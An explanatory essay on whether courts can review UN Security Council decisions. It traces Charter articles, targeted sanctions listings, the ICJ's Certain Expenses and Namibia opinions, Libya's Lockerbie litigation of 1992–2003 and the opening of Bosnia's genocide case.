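# Judicial Review of Security Council Decisions: Lockerbie, Kadi and the Sanctions Ombudsperson

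## What the Security Council can order, and who can review it

The United Nations Security Council is the fifteen-member body with the main responsibility for international peace and security. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace, it can order every member state to stop trading with a country, for instance, or to freeze the assets of one named person. Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body's decision is lawful, with some legal consequence if it is not. The Charter does not give any court the power to review the Council's decisions in this way.

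Courts have still faced the question, because states and people affected by the Council's decisions have turned to them. In 1992 Libya took the dispute over the Lockerbie bombing to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose name a Council committee put on a terrorism list in October 2001, went to the courts of the European Union. The Council later created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal from that list. All these episodes raise the question of whether a court can hold to account a body that judges for the whole world.

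### Votes and powers

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on the Council permanently. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the Charter of the United Nations, any decision not about procedure needs nine votes in favour, including the concurring votes of the permanent members. A permanent member can therefore veto a resolution by voting against it, but in practice abstaining does not block one. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council acts under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. This rule does not apply under Chapter VII, so a state may vote for binding measures against its adversary.

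Five articles of the UN Charter matter most here. In Article 24, members give the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The article also requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's Purposes and Principles. In Article 25, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". That phrase could describe how members must carry out decisions or which decisions they must carry out. On the second reading, a decision that breaches the Charter is not binding.

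Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists, and the Charter does not define a threat. Once the Council has made that finding, it can order measures short of armed force under Article 41. The examples there are breaks in economic relations, transport, communications and diplomacy. The list is open because it is introduced by the word "include", but none of the examples concerns an individual. Under Article 103, a member's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. On the face of that article, a government that has promised fair trials in a human rights treaty must still follow a contrary order from the Council.

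The Charter's text is less clear about how far law limits the Council itself. Article 24 refers to the Purposes in Article 1, which mentions "the principles of justice and international law". But that phrase applies to the peaceful settlement of disputes, not to the collective measures named just before it. Those who think the Council has a free hand can rely on this wording. Opponents can answer that respect for human rights is also among the Purposes, and that a power tied to stated purposes cannot be unlimited.

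### From embargoes to lists of names

For decades the Council imposed sanctions on countries. It placed comprehensive embargoes on Southern Rhodesia and, in the 1990s, on Iraq, the former Yugoslavia and Haiti. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) traces the change that followed to the humanitarian cost of the Iraqi embargo, which persuaded governments that sanctions should hit those responsible and spare the population. Switzerland, Germany and Sweden ran expert meetings between 1998 and 2002 on how to design such sanctions. The first, held at Interlaken on financial sanctions, included no formal discussion of the rights of the people who would be named. Officials assumed that the targets would be politicians and their circle.

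In October 1999 the Council adopted resolution 1267, which imposed sanctions on the Taliban, then in control of most of Afghanistan, and set up a committee to run them. Biersteker and van den Herik date the first UN listing of an individual to April 2000, when the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, was listed. That date is debatable because the Council had already ordered travel bans on senior officials of UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, in 1997. The Council then expanded the sanctions on an unprecedented scale. It added Osama bin Laden and al-Qaida in December 2000, and in January 2002 it removed the link to Afghan territory, so that a listed person could be anywhere. By 2025, according to Biersteker and van den Herik, 879 people and entities were on UN sanctions lists of all kinds, 536 of them for reasons other than terrorism.

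The target's legal position also changed. Unlike a country under embargo, a listed shopkeeper has no ambassador in New York and no chance of bringing a case in The Hague.

### One listing, from proposal to frozen account

Suppose a government suspects a trader with a bank account in Stockholm of sending money to al-Qaida. It sends his name to the 1267 Committee with a statement of the case against him, which often relies on secret intelligence. The Committee consists of all fifteen Council members and decides by consensus, so any member can block the listing. It holds no hearing, and the trader does not know that his name is under discussion. If no member objects, his name goes on the 1267 list. Since 2008 the Committee has also published a short statement of its reasons, called a narrative summary.

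The listing freezes assets only once it is implemented, which each state must do by statute, by order or, in the European Union, by regulation. The European Commission, the Union's executive, adds the name to the annex of a regulation that applies directly in all member states, and the bank in Stockholm must then block the account without waiting for a Swedish court. Listing also brings a travel ban and an arms embargo. Since December 2002 states have been able to release money for food, rent, medicine and legal fees after notifying the Committee. In 2000 the trader had no procedure for getting off the list. From 2002 he could ask his own government to raise the matter with the government that had proposed listing him, which helped only if his own government was willing.

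Courts can review this chain at several points. A court in the proposing state can examine whether that state's officials acted lawfully in proposing the name, and a court in any Committee member state can do the same for its government's consent. The UK Supreme Court did the latter in 2016, when it reviewed Britain's decision to lift its objection to the listing of Hani Youssef, an Egyptian living in London, and found for the government. No court has jurisdiction over the Committee's own decision, and the UN is immune from suit in national courts. The implementing measure is the easiest to challenge because it is an ordinary legal act of a state or of the European Union.

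A court can also order a government to seek the removal of a name already on the list. In 2005 a Brussels court ordered Belgium to do this for a couple, Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck. Belgium asked the Committee to remove them, but the order did not bind the Committee's other members, and the couple stayed on the list until 2009.

Biersteker and van den Herik count fifty court challenges to UN listings that ended between 2000 and 2023. Nineteen ended before the Ombudsperson's office began work in 2010, and all but one of those concerned the 1267 list.

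### Four forms of judicial review

Direct annulment is the strongest form of review. A court with this power examines the decision itself and, if it finds the decision unlawful, strikes it down for everyone. The courts of the European Union can annul the Union's own regulations, but no court can annul a Security Council resolution.

Incidental review happens when a court must settle whether a decision is lawful in order to decide a case about something else. If one state sues another under a treaty and the defendant relies on a Council resolution, the judges may have to determine whether the resolution is valid before they can rule on the claim. If they found it invalid, the defendant would lose that defence in the case. The resolution would not be annulled, though other governments would surely take notice of the finding.

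A court reviewing an implementing measure tests only the local act that carries out the UN decision. It can annul a regulation or quash an order, which unfreezes the assets in that jurisdiction. The person remains on the UN list, however, and the state is still bound by Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decision. A government that loses such a case must therefore disobey either its own judges or the Council, unless the Council changes its decision.

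A court can avoid that collision by reading the resolution narrowly. It assumes the Council did not mean to require a breach of fundamental rights, and looks for a reading that leaves governments room to respect them. If it finds one, the government can no longer blame the Council for its own actions. This depends on loose wording, so if a resolution names a target and orders its assets frozen, there may be nothing left to interpret.

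### San Francisco, 1945

The governments that negotiated the UN Charter at the San Francisco conference chose not to provide for a reviewing court. In *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*, a report for the Institute of International Law, Arsanjani (2019) reconstructs the debate from the conference records. Belgium made several proposals for who would have the final say on the Charter's meaning, including that disagreements between UN organs go to the International Court of Justice and, separately, that the General Assembly have "sovereign competence" to interpret the text.

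Its boldest proposal would have let any state that was party to a dispute before the Council ask the Court whether a recommendation or decision, adopted or proposed, infringed its "essential rights". If the Court thought so, the Council would have had to reconsider the matter or hand it to the General Assembly. Even this was weaker than annulment, because the judges would have sent the question back to a political body.

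The conference's four sponsors (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) and France opposed the idea. The Soviet delegate said that appeals would weaken the Council's authority and might even make it a defendant before the Court. Britain warned that the judges would end up deciding political questions, which would harm their judicial role. The American and British delegates also called the safeguard unnecessary, because the Charter already obliged the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. In making that argument, they accepted that the Council had legal limits and rejected only the idea that a court should enforce them.

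Belgium withdrew the proposal, explaining that Council decisions under the chapter on peaceful settlement were only recommendations. Arsanjani infers that the Belgians may not have had binding Chapter VII decisions in mind. If so, the episode is weaker evidence than it seems that the drafters placed Chapter VII beyond any court. But the Soviet objection, that a Council open to appeal could not keep the peace, applies more strongly to binding orders than to recommendations. It is hard to imagine the same governments refusing review of recommendations but accepting it for binding orders.

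The conference's legal committee was asked who should interpret the Charter and recommended no provision on the question. It reasoned that each organ would inevitably interpret the parts that concerned its own work. Two organs that disagreed could ask the Court for an opinion, appoint a committee of jurists or hold a joint conference. An interpretation that was "not generally acceptable" would have no binding force, but the committee did not say who would decide whether an interpretation met that test. Each organ therefore makes the initial judgment about its own powers, and no body is designated to make the final decision.

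Franck (1992), in *The "Powers of Appreciation"*, compared the Charter with the US Constitution, which also does not specify who decides whether the political branches have exceeded their powers. The US Supreme Court nevertheless claimed that role in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803, while ruling in the government's favour. Franck thought the International Court of Justice was moving the same way in the first round of Libya's case. He noted that the parallel is weak in one respect, because the delegates at San Francisco considered giving the Court a say over each organ's powers and rejected the proposal.

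### What the International Court of Justice has said

A question about the Council can reach the Court through a dispute between states or a request for an advisory opinion. The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, for example in a treaty, and its judgment binds only them. Individuals cannot bring such a case, and nobody can bring one against the Council. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from the General Assembly, the Council or another UN body that the Assembly has authorised to ask. It carries weight but is not binding.

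*Certain Expenses* was an advisory case. The UN had sent peacekeepers to the Middle East in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960, and several members, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay for one or both operations, arguing that the UN had not authorised them properly. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which members must bear under Article 17. The Court answered yes by nine votes to five, according to the summary in its *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). France had wanted the Assembly to ask as well whether the spending decisions conformed to the Charter, but the Assembly voted that down. The Court's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* shows that the judges considered whether this vote prevented them from examining conformity with the Charter, decided that it did not,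 and examined it.

The International Court of Justice (1962) reasoned that money spent for something outside the purposes of the United Nations could not be an expense of the Organization. But when the UN takes action that can fairly claim to serve one of those purposes, the action is presumed to be within its powers. The Court explained this presumption of validity by noting that national legal systems often have a procedure for testing the validity of a government's acts, while the Charter has none for the acts of UN organs. Each organ must therefore determine its own jurisdiction "in the first place at least", which leaves room for another body to review that determination later.

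The presumption can be rebutted, but the burden is on the challenger. The Court had already advised against an organ in 1960, when it found that the assembly of the UN's shipping agency had wrongly kept Liberia and Panama off a safety committee. The agency then formed a new committee. In its 1962 opinion, the Court did not specify what would be enough to rebut the presumption for an organ like the Council.

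Judge Spender, a member of the majority, argued for finality in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Percy Spender*. He thought it would be "anarchic" if each state could decide for itself which expenses counted and refuse to pay the rest. Something close to this happened when France and the Soviet Union kept refusing to pay after the Assembly accepted the Court's opinion. The Assembly avoided formal votes during its 1964–65 session so that nobody had to apply the Charter rule that takes away the vote of a member two years in arrears.

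The *Namibia* opinion of 1971 dealt more directly with the Council's own decisions. South Africa had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and in 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and called on states to avoid dealings that implied it was legal. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences followed for states. South Africa argued that the resolutions were invalid, among other things because two permanent members had abstained when the Council voted to request the opinion. The Court answered that, by long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution.

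The judges said that the Court "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over decisions of the UN organs concerned. But because South Africa and others had raised objections, they examined those objections in their reasoning and rejected them, which in practice was incidental review. They also held that a resolution must be presumed validly adopted if an organ passed it under its own rules of procedure and the organ's president declared it adopted. They further held that Article 25 can make a Council decision binding even outside Chapter VII, depending on its wording and context.

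The Court declared, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia, and by eleven to four that other UN members had to treat its presence there as illegal. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice, one of the two dissenters on the first point, objected that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to change the world order. South Africa stayed, and Namibia became independent only in 1990.

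Both opinions share a weakness as precedents for controlling the Council. In each case, a UN organ had asked the question, and the Court's answer supported what the UN had already done. No state had yet asked the Court to stop Chapter VII sanctions against it.

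## Lockerbie: Libya's case at the International Court of Justice, 1992–2003

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, flying from London to New York, over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. All 259 people on board died, 190 of them Americans, as did eleven people on the ground. Suspicion fell first on a Palestinian group that reputedly operated from Syria. *The Lockerbie Controversy* (Zubel, 1999) recounts the case against Libya as the press reported it three years after the bombing. A main piece of evidence was the bomb's timer, allegedly from a batch of twenty that a Libyan official had received in 1985 and 1986. Investigators believed that the bomb had flown from Malta to Frankfurt and been loaded with the Pan Am baggage there.

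In November 1991 a grand jury in Washington indicted two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifa Fhimah, and Scotland's chief prosecutor, the Lord Advocate, also charged them. Investigators said both men worked for Libyan intelligence. On 27 November the American and British governments declared that Libya must surrender them for trial, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, disclose all it knew of the crime, "including all the remaining timers", and pay appropriate compensation. France had its own demands over UTA Flight 772, a French airliner that a bomb had destroyed over Niger in 1989.

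Libya refused to hand the men over, and it had a respectable legal argument. Libya, the United States and Britain were all parties to the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty against attacks on civil aircraft. Under Article 7, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or, "without exception whatsoever", submit the case to its own prosecutors. Article 8 makes extradition subject to the law of the state that receives the request, and Libyan law forbade the extradition of Libyans. Libya maintained that it had opened an inquiry and passed the case to its prosecutors, as Article 7 required. It had also asked the United States for its evidence under Article 11, which obliges the parties to give one another "the greatest measure of assistance" in criminal proceedings, but the United States had declined. On this view, the United States and Britain were breaking the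 treaty by trying to force a surrender that it left to Libya's choice.

The obvious weakness of Libya's argument was that its prosecutors would have been prosecuting agents of their own government for a crime it had allegedly ordered, and Washington and London did not believe that such a trial could be impartial. But the Montreal Convention contains no exception for suspects who work for the state that holds them. To get more than the treaty gave them, the two governments needed another source of law, and as permanent members of the Security Council they could seek one there.

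### January to April 1992

On 18 January 1992 Libya wrote to propose arbitration, a step the Convention requires before one party can take another to the International Court of Justice. Britain did not reply. Three days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 731, in which it deplored Libya's failure to respond to the American, British and French requests and urged it to do so. The resolution was not binding, because the Council was not yet acting under Chapter VII and only urged Libya to respond.

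On 3 March Libya filed separate cases against two members of the Council, the United States and the United Kingdom, because no state can sue the Council itself. The same day it asked for provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect a party's rights until the Court gives judgment. It wanted the Court to stop both governments from coercing it into surrendering the two men, and to prevent any step that would prejudice its rights in the proceedings. The State Department's legal adviser answered on 6 March that the action Libya requested was unnecessary and "could be misconstrued".

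The judges heard argument from 26 to 28 March. Both sides openly discussed the possibility that the Council would impose sanctions within days. Libya asked the Court to order the United States not to take any initiative in the Council that would impair Libya's right to try the suspects itself. The United States objected that this amounted to restraining the Council through its members.

On 31 March, three days after the hearings closed, the Council adopted resolution 748 by ten votes to none, with Cape Verde, China, India, Morocco and Zimbabwe abstaining. This time it acted under Chapter VII. It determined that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism by concrete actions and to answer the requests was a threat to international peace, and decided that Libya "must now comply". From 15 April all states were to refuse flights to and from Libya, stop supplying it with aircraft parts and arms, and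 reduce the staff of its embassies. Paragraph 7 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 748 (1992)* (1992) called on states to apply these measures regardless of their rights or obligations under any international agreement, which covered the Montreal Convention without naming it.

Acting under Chapter VII also allowed Britain and the United States to vote on resolution 748. Under Chapter VI they would have had to abstain as parties to the dispute, leaving the resolution with eight votes, one too few to pass. The measures were harder to end than to impose, because they were to last until the Council decided that Libya had complied, and any permanent member could veto that decision. After each of the Council's reviews in August and December 1992, its president reported that the members had not agreed on any change.

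The United States sent the new resolution to the Court on 2 April. Two days later the Court invited the parties to comment on it by 7 April. Libya replied that the Court and the Council each had their own competence, with no hierarchy between them, and that the Council had found a threat to peace "simply as a pretext to avoid applying the Montreal Convention". The United States answered that the Charter now required Libya to obey the resolution, whatever its rights under the Convention. The Court issued its order on 14 April, the day before the sanctions took effect.

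Zubel has no doubt that the Council rushed the resolution through to pre-empt the Court. Judge Shigeru Oda, who presided because the Court's President was British, thought that the Council had acted in haste and must have known that the judges could not yet have reached a considered decision. The dates only partly support this. In January the Council had asked the Secretary-General to seek Libya's cooperation, and he reported on 11 February and again on 3 March, the day Libya filed its cases. Sanctions were the foreseeable next step in a process that had begun six weeks before that. It is just as fair to suspect that Libya went to the Court to forestall the Council. The dates do show, however, that the Council felt no obligation to wait for the Court.

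### The order of 14 April

The Court refused provisional measures by eleven votes to five, in two orders with the same reasoning. The order in the American case, the International Court of Justice's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), starts from Article 25 of the Charter, which requires Libya and the United States, as members of the United Nations, to carry out the Council's decisions. Prima facie (on a first view, without a final finding), that duty covers resolution 748. Under Article 103, it prevails over obligations under any other international agreement, including the Montreal Convention. Libya's rights under the Convention, whatever they had been before 31 March, therefore "cannot now be regarded as appropriate for protection" by interim measures. The Court added that an order in Libya's favour would probably impair rights that the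 United States appeared to have gained from the resolution.

This reasoning depends on the finding that resolution 748 is binding. If Article 25 obliges members to carry out only those decisions that respect the Charter, an unlawful resolution creates no duty that could prevail over the Convention under Article 103. Libya had given the judges a reason to doubt the resolution by calling the finding of a threat to peace a pretext. They recorded the allegation but did not discuss it. They said that they did not have to determine the resolution's legal effect definitively at this stage, and they left open every other question in the case, including whether the Court had jurisdiction.

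Article 103 mentions only international agreements, not customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. Oda pointed out that Libya's real grievance was the pressure on it to extradite its own nationals, and that the right to refuse this was a sovereign right under general international law. Libya had instead sued over its specific rights under the Convention, and Oda thought this mismatch was the better reason to refuse interim measures. Libya had little choice, because the Convention was its only route into the Court. Franck speculated about what would have happened if Libya had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, as Britain had, and sued Britain over its sovereign rights. The majority could not then have relied on Article 103 alone.

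### What the judges wrote separately

Thirteen of the sixteen judges wrote or joined a separate opinion, a dissent or a declaration, going much further than the order. Manfred Lachs of Poland, who voted with the majority, called the Court the guardian of legality for the whole international community, "within and without the United Nations". He warned against reading the order as an abdication of the Court's powers, but also wrote that the Court must respect the Council's binding decisions as part of the law it applies. He evidently saw no contradiction between guarding legality and respecting those decisions, but he did not explain what the Court should do when a binding decision is itself illegal.

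Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana, also in the majority, thought that Libya had an arguable case for protection until the resolution made its rights unenforceable. He saw the conflict as one between Libya's obligations under the resolution and under the Convention, rather than between the powers of the Court and those of the Council. He could therefore decide for the respondents without addressing the Council's limits, but he still asked whether the Council could override the legal rights of states and, if its power had limits, which body could say what they were. He did not answer either question. He also noticed a flaw in the respondents' position. They wanted the suspects handed over because they said a Libyan court would not be impartial, yet they had already demanded compensation, which Libya would owe only if the two men were guilty.

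Four other members of the majority, Jens Evensen, Nikolai Tarassov, Gilbert Guillaume and Andrés Aguilar Mawdsley, conceded that before the Council stepped in, Britain and the United States had been entitled to ask for the men and Libya had been entitled to refuse. On their account, the Council created a new duty for Libya on a point where existing law favoured it, and did so at the request of the two states opposing Libya in the dispute.

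Ni Zhengyu of China would have rejected the request on a narrower ground. The Convention allows six months to organise an arbitration, and Libya had waited about six weeks. Rejection on that ground would have left Libya free to return to the Court later in the year, though it would still have had to deal with the resolution.

The dissenters disagreed with the majority mainly about what the Court could still do after the resolution. Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria saw two disputes, a legal one over extradition, which belonged to the Court, and a political one over Libya's responsibility for terrorism, which belonged to the Council. In his view, Libya had met every condition for interim protection, and the Council had then "annihilated" its rights. He accepted that the resolution had to be presumed valid at this stage, but he thought the Court could still have issued a general appeal to all parties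 not to aggravate the dispute, and he regretted that it had not. Raymond Ranjeva of Madagascar and Bola Ajibola of Nigeria argued for similar measures.

Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka wrote the dissent that scholars quote most often on the Council's limits. He held that the Council must act in accordance with the principles of international law, and that the Court may examine a matter the Council has considered under Chapter VI. He regarded resolution 731 as only a recommendation. But he considered decisions under Chapter VII prima facie binding on all members. According to the Court's summary of his opinion, such decisions "would not be the subject of examination by the Court". He voted against the order because he thought the Court could forbid both sides to use force without contradicting resolution 748.

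Only Ahmed El-Kosheri, the Egyptian lawyer whom Libya had appointed as its judge for the case, denied that the paragraph on surrender had any legal effect on the Court's jurisdiction, even provisionally. He also suggested that, pending a final decision, the two suspects should go into the custody of another state that could eventually provide a place for the trial acceptable to both sides.

### The judgments of 1998

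The sanctions did not lead Libya to surrender the suspects, and in November 1993 the Council adopted resolution 883, which froze Libyan government funds abroad and banned the sale of some oil equipment to Libya, though not Libya's oil exports. Under the resolution, the Council would be ready to suspend the sanctions once Libya had ensured that the two men appeared "before the appropriate United Kingdom or United States court" and had satisfied the French judges about UTA 772.

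In 1995 Britain and the United States asked the Court to dismiss Libya's cases without a hearing on the merits. The Court ruled on these preliminary objections on 27 February 1998, with a very different bench from that of 1992. Stephen Schwebel, an American who had voted with the majority in 1992, was now the Court's President but did not preside over either case. Vice-President Weeramantry presided instead. The British judge asked to be excused, and Britain appointed Sir Robert Jennings, the Court's President in 1992, to sit in its case.

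| Question | Libya v United Kingdom | Libya v United States | Judges who voted against Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Court have jurisdiction under the Montreal Convention? | Yes, 13–3 | Yes, 13–2 | Schwebel, Oda, Jennings |
| Are Libya's claims admissible despite the resolutions? | Yes, 12–4 | Yes, 12–3 | The same judges and Herczegh |
| Must the argument that the resolutions left the claims without object wait for the merits? | Yes, 10–6 | Yes, 10–5 | The same judges, Guillaume and Fleischhauer |

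Jennings voted only in the British case.

Britain argued that the Court had no jurisdiction because there was no dispute about the Convention and the real issue was Libya's reaction to a charge of state terrorism. The judges answered that the parties disagreed over whether the Convention governed the destruction of the aircraft at all, and that this was itself a dispute about its application. They also found narrower disputes over the duty to prosecute in Article 7 and the duty of assistance in Article 11. The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1998) rejected the point on which Ni had relied, finding that Libya did not have to wait out the six months because Britain had left Libya's proposal of arbitration unanswered and had made clear, when it sponsored resolution 731, that it would not arbitrate in any form.

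The next objection was that resolutions 748 and 883 had replaced whatever rights Libya had under the Convention. The Court held that it must judge its jurisdiction and the admissibility of a claim as of the date the application is filed. Libya filed on 3 March 1992, before either resolution existed. Resolution 731 did exist, but it was a recommendation and could not block the claim. The Court had applied the same rule in 1953, when it kept a case that Liechtenstein had brought against Guatemala even though Guatemala's acceptance of its jurisdiction had since expired. Here the rule also stopped a permanent member from ending a case against itself by obtaining a resolution after the application was filed, though the judges did not spell this out. It gave no protection against a binding resolution adopted before filing, so if the Council had adopted resolution 748 in February 1992, Libya might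 have had no admissible claim.

The respondents also argued that, even if the claims had been admissible in 1992, the resolutions had since left them without object, so a judgment could serve no purpose. The Court's rules allow it to uphold a preliminary objection, reject it, or declare that it is not exclusively preliminary and must wait for the merits. The majority took the last course. They reasoned that upholding the objection would require them to decide that Libya's rights under the Convention were incompatible with its duties under the resolutions, and that those duties prevailed under Articles 25 and 103. Those questions made up most of the case, so Libya would have lost on the merits without a hearing on them.

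Guillaume and Carl-August Fleischhauer of Germany thought that the Court could have answered the objection at once, as a distinct point of law. They had grounds for this, since neither the texts of the resolutions nor the Charter articles were in dispute, and in 1992 the Court had needed only two weeks to form a provisional view of how they fitted together. The majority's approach makes more sense if the answer might depend on something the Court had not yet heard, such as argument on whether the resolutions were valid or what exactly they required. However, the Court did not say in its judgment that the answer depended on anything of this kind.

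Schwebel objected to an implication that the majority had not spelled out, that the Court could overrule the Security Council. In his dissent he reviewed the records of the San Francisco conference and the Court's earlier opinions, and found "no shred of support" in the Charter for such a power. He accepted that the Council must obey the Charter, but argued that this did not give the Court the task of ensuring that it did. He was also sceptical of the analogy with national constitutional courts, since many democracies manage without them and the United Nations is neither a government nor a democracy. He worried that a state under sanctions would have every incentive to sue and to hold out while the case lasted, and Libya had by then held out for six years. Francisco Rezek of Brazil took the opposite view in a separate opinion, arguing that the Court had full competence to apply the law in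 a dispute between states, even if this meant scrutinising the decision of another UN organ.

### The trial in the Netherlands and the end of the case

Six months after the judgments, on 24 August 1998, Britain and the United States offered a trial before Scottish judges sitting in the Netherlands. Three days later, the Council unanimously endorsed the plan in resolution 1192 and decided to suspend the sanctions once the two men had arrived and France was satisfied. Libya handed them over on 5 April 1999, and the suspension took effect the same day.

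Three Scottish judges heard the case without a jury at Camp Zeist, a former air base near Utrecht. On 31 January 2001 they convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah. The Council had imposed sanctions for seven years to obtain the two men's trial. Megrahi received a life sentence and lost his appeal in 2002. The Scottish government released him on compassionate grounds in 2009, when he had cancer, and he died in Libya in 2012. Abu Agila Masud, whom American prosecutors accuse of building the bomb, has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial in Washington. In September 2026 the judge was considering 19 January for the start of jury selection (Kunzelman 2026, *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man charged in 1988*).

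The cases in The Hague were still pending when the criminal trial ended. The parties exchanged written arguments on the merits until 2001, but the Court never held a hearing on them. In August 2003 Libya told the Council that it accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials, and it agreed to pay the families US$2.7 billion, a figure that AFP's *US trial of alleged Lockerbie bomb-maker may begin in January* also gives. On 9 September the parties jointly told the Court that they were discontinuing both cases "with prejudice", which meant that Libya could not bring the same claims again. The Court removed the cases from its list the next day, without having ruled on whether resolutions 748 and 883 were valid. On 12 September the Council lifted the sanctions for good, with France and the United States abstaining.

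The order of events suggests that the pending case pushed the Council towards the compromise. Britain and the United States had insisted for six years on a trial in Scotland or the United States. They dropped that condition within six months of losing on their preliminary objections, while they had to prepare written arguments on the point they had hoped to avoid. There is also evidence beyond the timing. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity resolved that its members would stop applying the sanctions from September unless the two governments accepted a trial in a neutral country, and it cited the Court's judgments in support. African governments were threatening to disobey a Chapter VII resolution, and they could use the judgments to present this as respect for law.

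Other causes also contributed, some of them older than the judgments. El-Kosheri had proposed a trial in a third state in 1992. In January 1994 Robert Black, a Scottish law professor, suggested one under Scots law in the Netherlands, and Libya accepted the idea in principle. Support for the sanctions was weakening in Africa and the Arab world before the Court ruled, Britain had a new government from May 1997, and many of the victims' families wanted a trial wherever it could be held. Britain and the United States also gave up less than it may appear, because a Scottish court in the Netherlands is still an "appropriate United Kingdom court" within the meaning of resolution 883. By September 2003 Libya had surrendered the suspects, accepted responsibility for its officials and agreed to pay compensation, as the declaration of November 1991 had demanded. In return it had obtained a change of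 venue and an end to sanctions.

The litigation probably made the offer come sooner, mainly because it gave other governments a reason to defy the sanctions. It is much less likely that Britain and the United States feared a ruling against the resolutions. In 1992 even Bedjaoui and Weeramantry had accepted resolution 748 as binding for the time being, and any judgment on the merits was still years away.

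### Did the Court claim a power of review?

Franck's comparison of the order with *Marbury v. Madison* rests on three options he thought the judges had in 1992. They could have suspended the sanctions until they knew whether Libya was right. They could have refused because Libya had not shown, at this early stage, that the Council had exceeded its powers or acted in bad faith. Or they could have declared that they could never grant relief that required a finding against a Chapter VII decision. The first two assume that the Court may review the Council's decisions, and the third denies it. Franck thought the majority had chosen the second, "if rather softly", because it had sided with the Council by applying the Charter to the resolution, which meant reviewing the resolution.

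The wording of the order gives some support to the view that the Court left open whether it could review the resolution. The judges called the resolution binding prima facie, and said that they did not have to determine its effect definitively "at this stage". If they had thought they could never decide the question, they could easily have said so. But the Court says something similar whenever it rules on interim measures, because such a ruling must not prejudge the merits. Applying Article 103 is also different from reviewing a resolution. A court can hold that the Charter prevails over other treaties without asking whether the Council was entitled to adopt the resolution, and the order contains no more analysis of the Council's powers than that requires.

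*Marbury* is also a poor match. Chief Justice John Marshall expressly claimed the power of review and used it to refuse to apply a section of an Act of Congress that conflicted with the Constitution. The International Court of Justice neither claimed such a power nor set aside a Council decision. Franck relied largely on the separate opinions, where he saw majority and dissenting judges agreeing that the Council's powers have limits and that the Council cannot be the only judge of them. The opinions of Lachs and Shahabuddeen can be read that way. Franck also quotes Weeramantry on the existence of limits, but Weeramantry held that the Council was the only judge of them for the kind of decision before the Court.

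Zubel reads the 1992 order as a prudent way to avoid a conflict with the Council without giving up the underlying dispute. This reading is closer to the order's text, but it fits the 1998 judgments less well. By then the respondents were arguing that the resolutions had left Libya's claims without object, and the Court could have avoided the question by agreeing. Ten judges instead kept the claims alive, knowing that the effect of the resolutions would be the main issue when the case came back.

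Even then the Court might not have ruled on validity. It could have decided that Libya had not complied with the Convention, or that the resolutions were lawful on any view of the Council's powers, as it did when it addressed objections to the Council's resolutions in the *Namibia* opinion. The two rounds together show at most that a state's lawsuit does not lapse because the Council has ruled against it, and that a majority in 1998 was willing to hear argument about the effect of a Chapter VII resolution. Franck's larger claim needed a judgment on the merits to support it, and Libya had little reason to press for one once the sanctions were suspended in April 1999.

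## Bosnia and Tadić: two courts ask whether the Council has legal limits

While Libya's case was pending, Bosnia and Herzegovina brought the International Court of Justice a harder question about Chapter VII. Libya had complained that a resolution overrode its treaty rights, whereas Bosnia complained that one left it unable to defend its people against genocide.

In September 1991, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, the Council adopted resolution 713, which ordered all states to stop delivering weapons and military equipment there. The government in Belgrade had asked for the embargo. Bosnia declared independence in March 1992 and joined the UN in May. By then its mostly Muslim government was at war with Bosnian Serb forces that had Belgrade's support, and the Council kept the embargo on both sides.

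On 20 March 1993 Bosnia sued Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, under the Genocide Convention of 1948, whose parties undertake to prevent and punish genocide. On 8 April the Court unanimously ordered Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. By thirteen votes to one, it added that Yugoslavia should ensure that forces under its direction or influence did not commit genocide. The atrocities continued, and on 27 July Bosnia returned with ten further requests. In one, it asked the Court to declare that its government "must have the means" to prevent genocide against its own people. This request was plainly aimed at the embargo, though it did not name it.

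The Court reaffirmed its April measures on 13 September and granted none of the new ones. It reasoned that Bosnia's request about means of defence sought nothing from Yugoslavia, the only other party to the case. Bosnia wanted the Court to declare its rights for the benefit of the whole world, which interim measures cannot do. The majority therefore never had to discuss resolution 713.

### Lauterpacht's separate opinion

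Elihu Lauterpacht, the British lawyer whom Bosnia had appointed as its judge for the case, voted for the order but thought that the Court should also address the embargo. The *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht* (Lauterpacht, 1993) began with Bosnia's suggestion that the resolution no longer covered it because the "Yugoslavia" it named had ceased to exist. He saw some logic in this. But the Council had reaffirmed the embargo several times since Bosnia's independence, and on 29 June 1993 a proposal to exempt Bosnia had won only six of the nine votes it needed, with nine abstentions. After that vote, a court could hardly find that the Council had meant to leave Bosnia out of the embargo.

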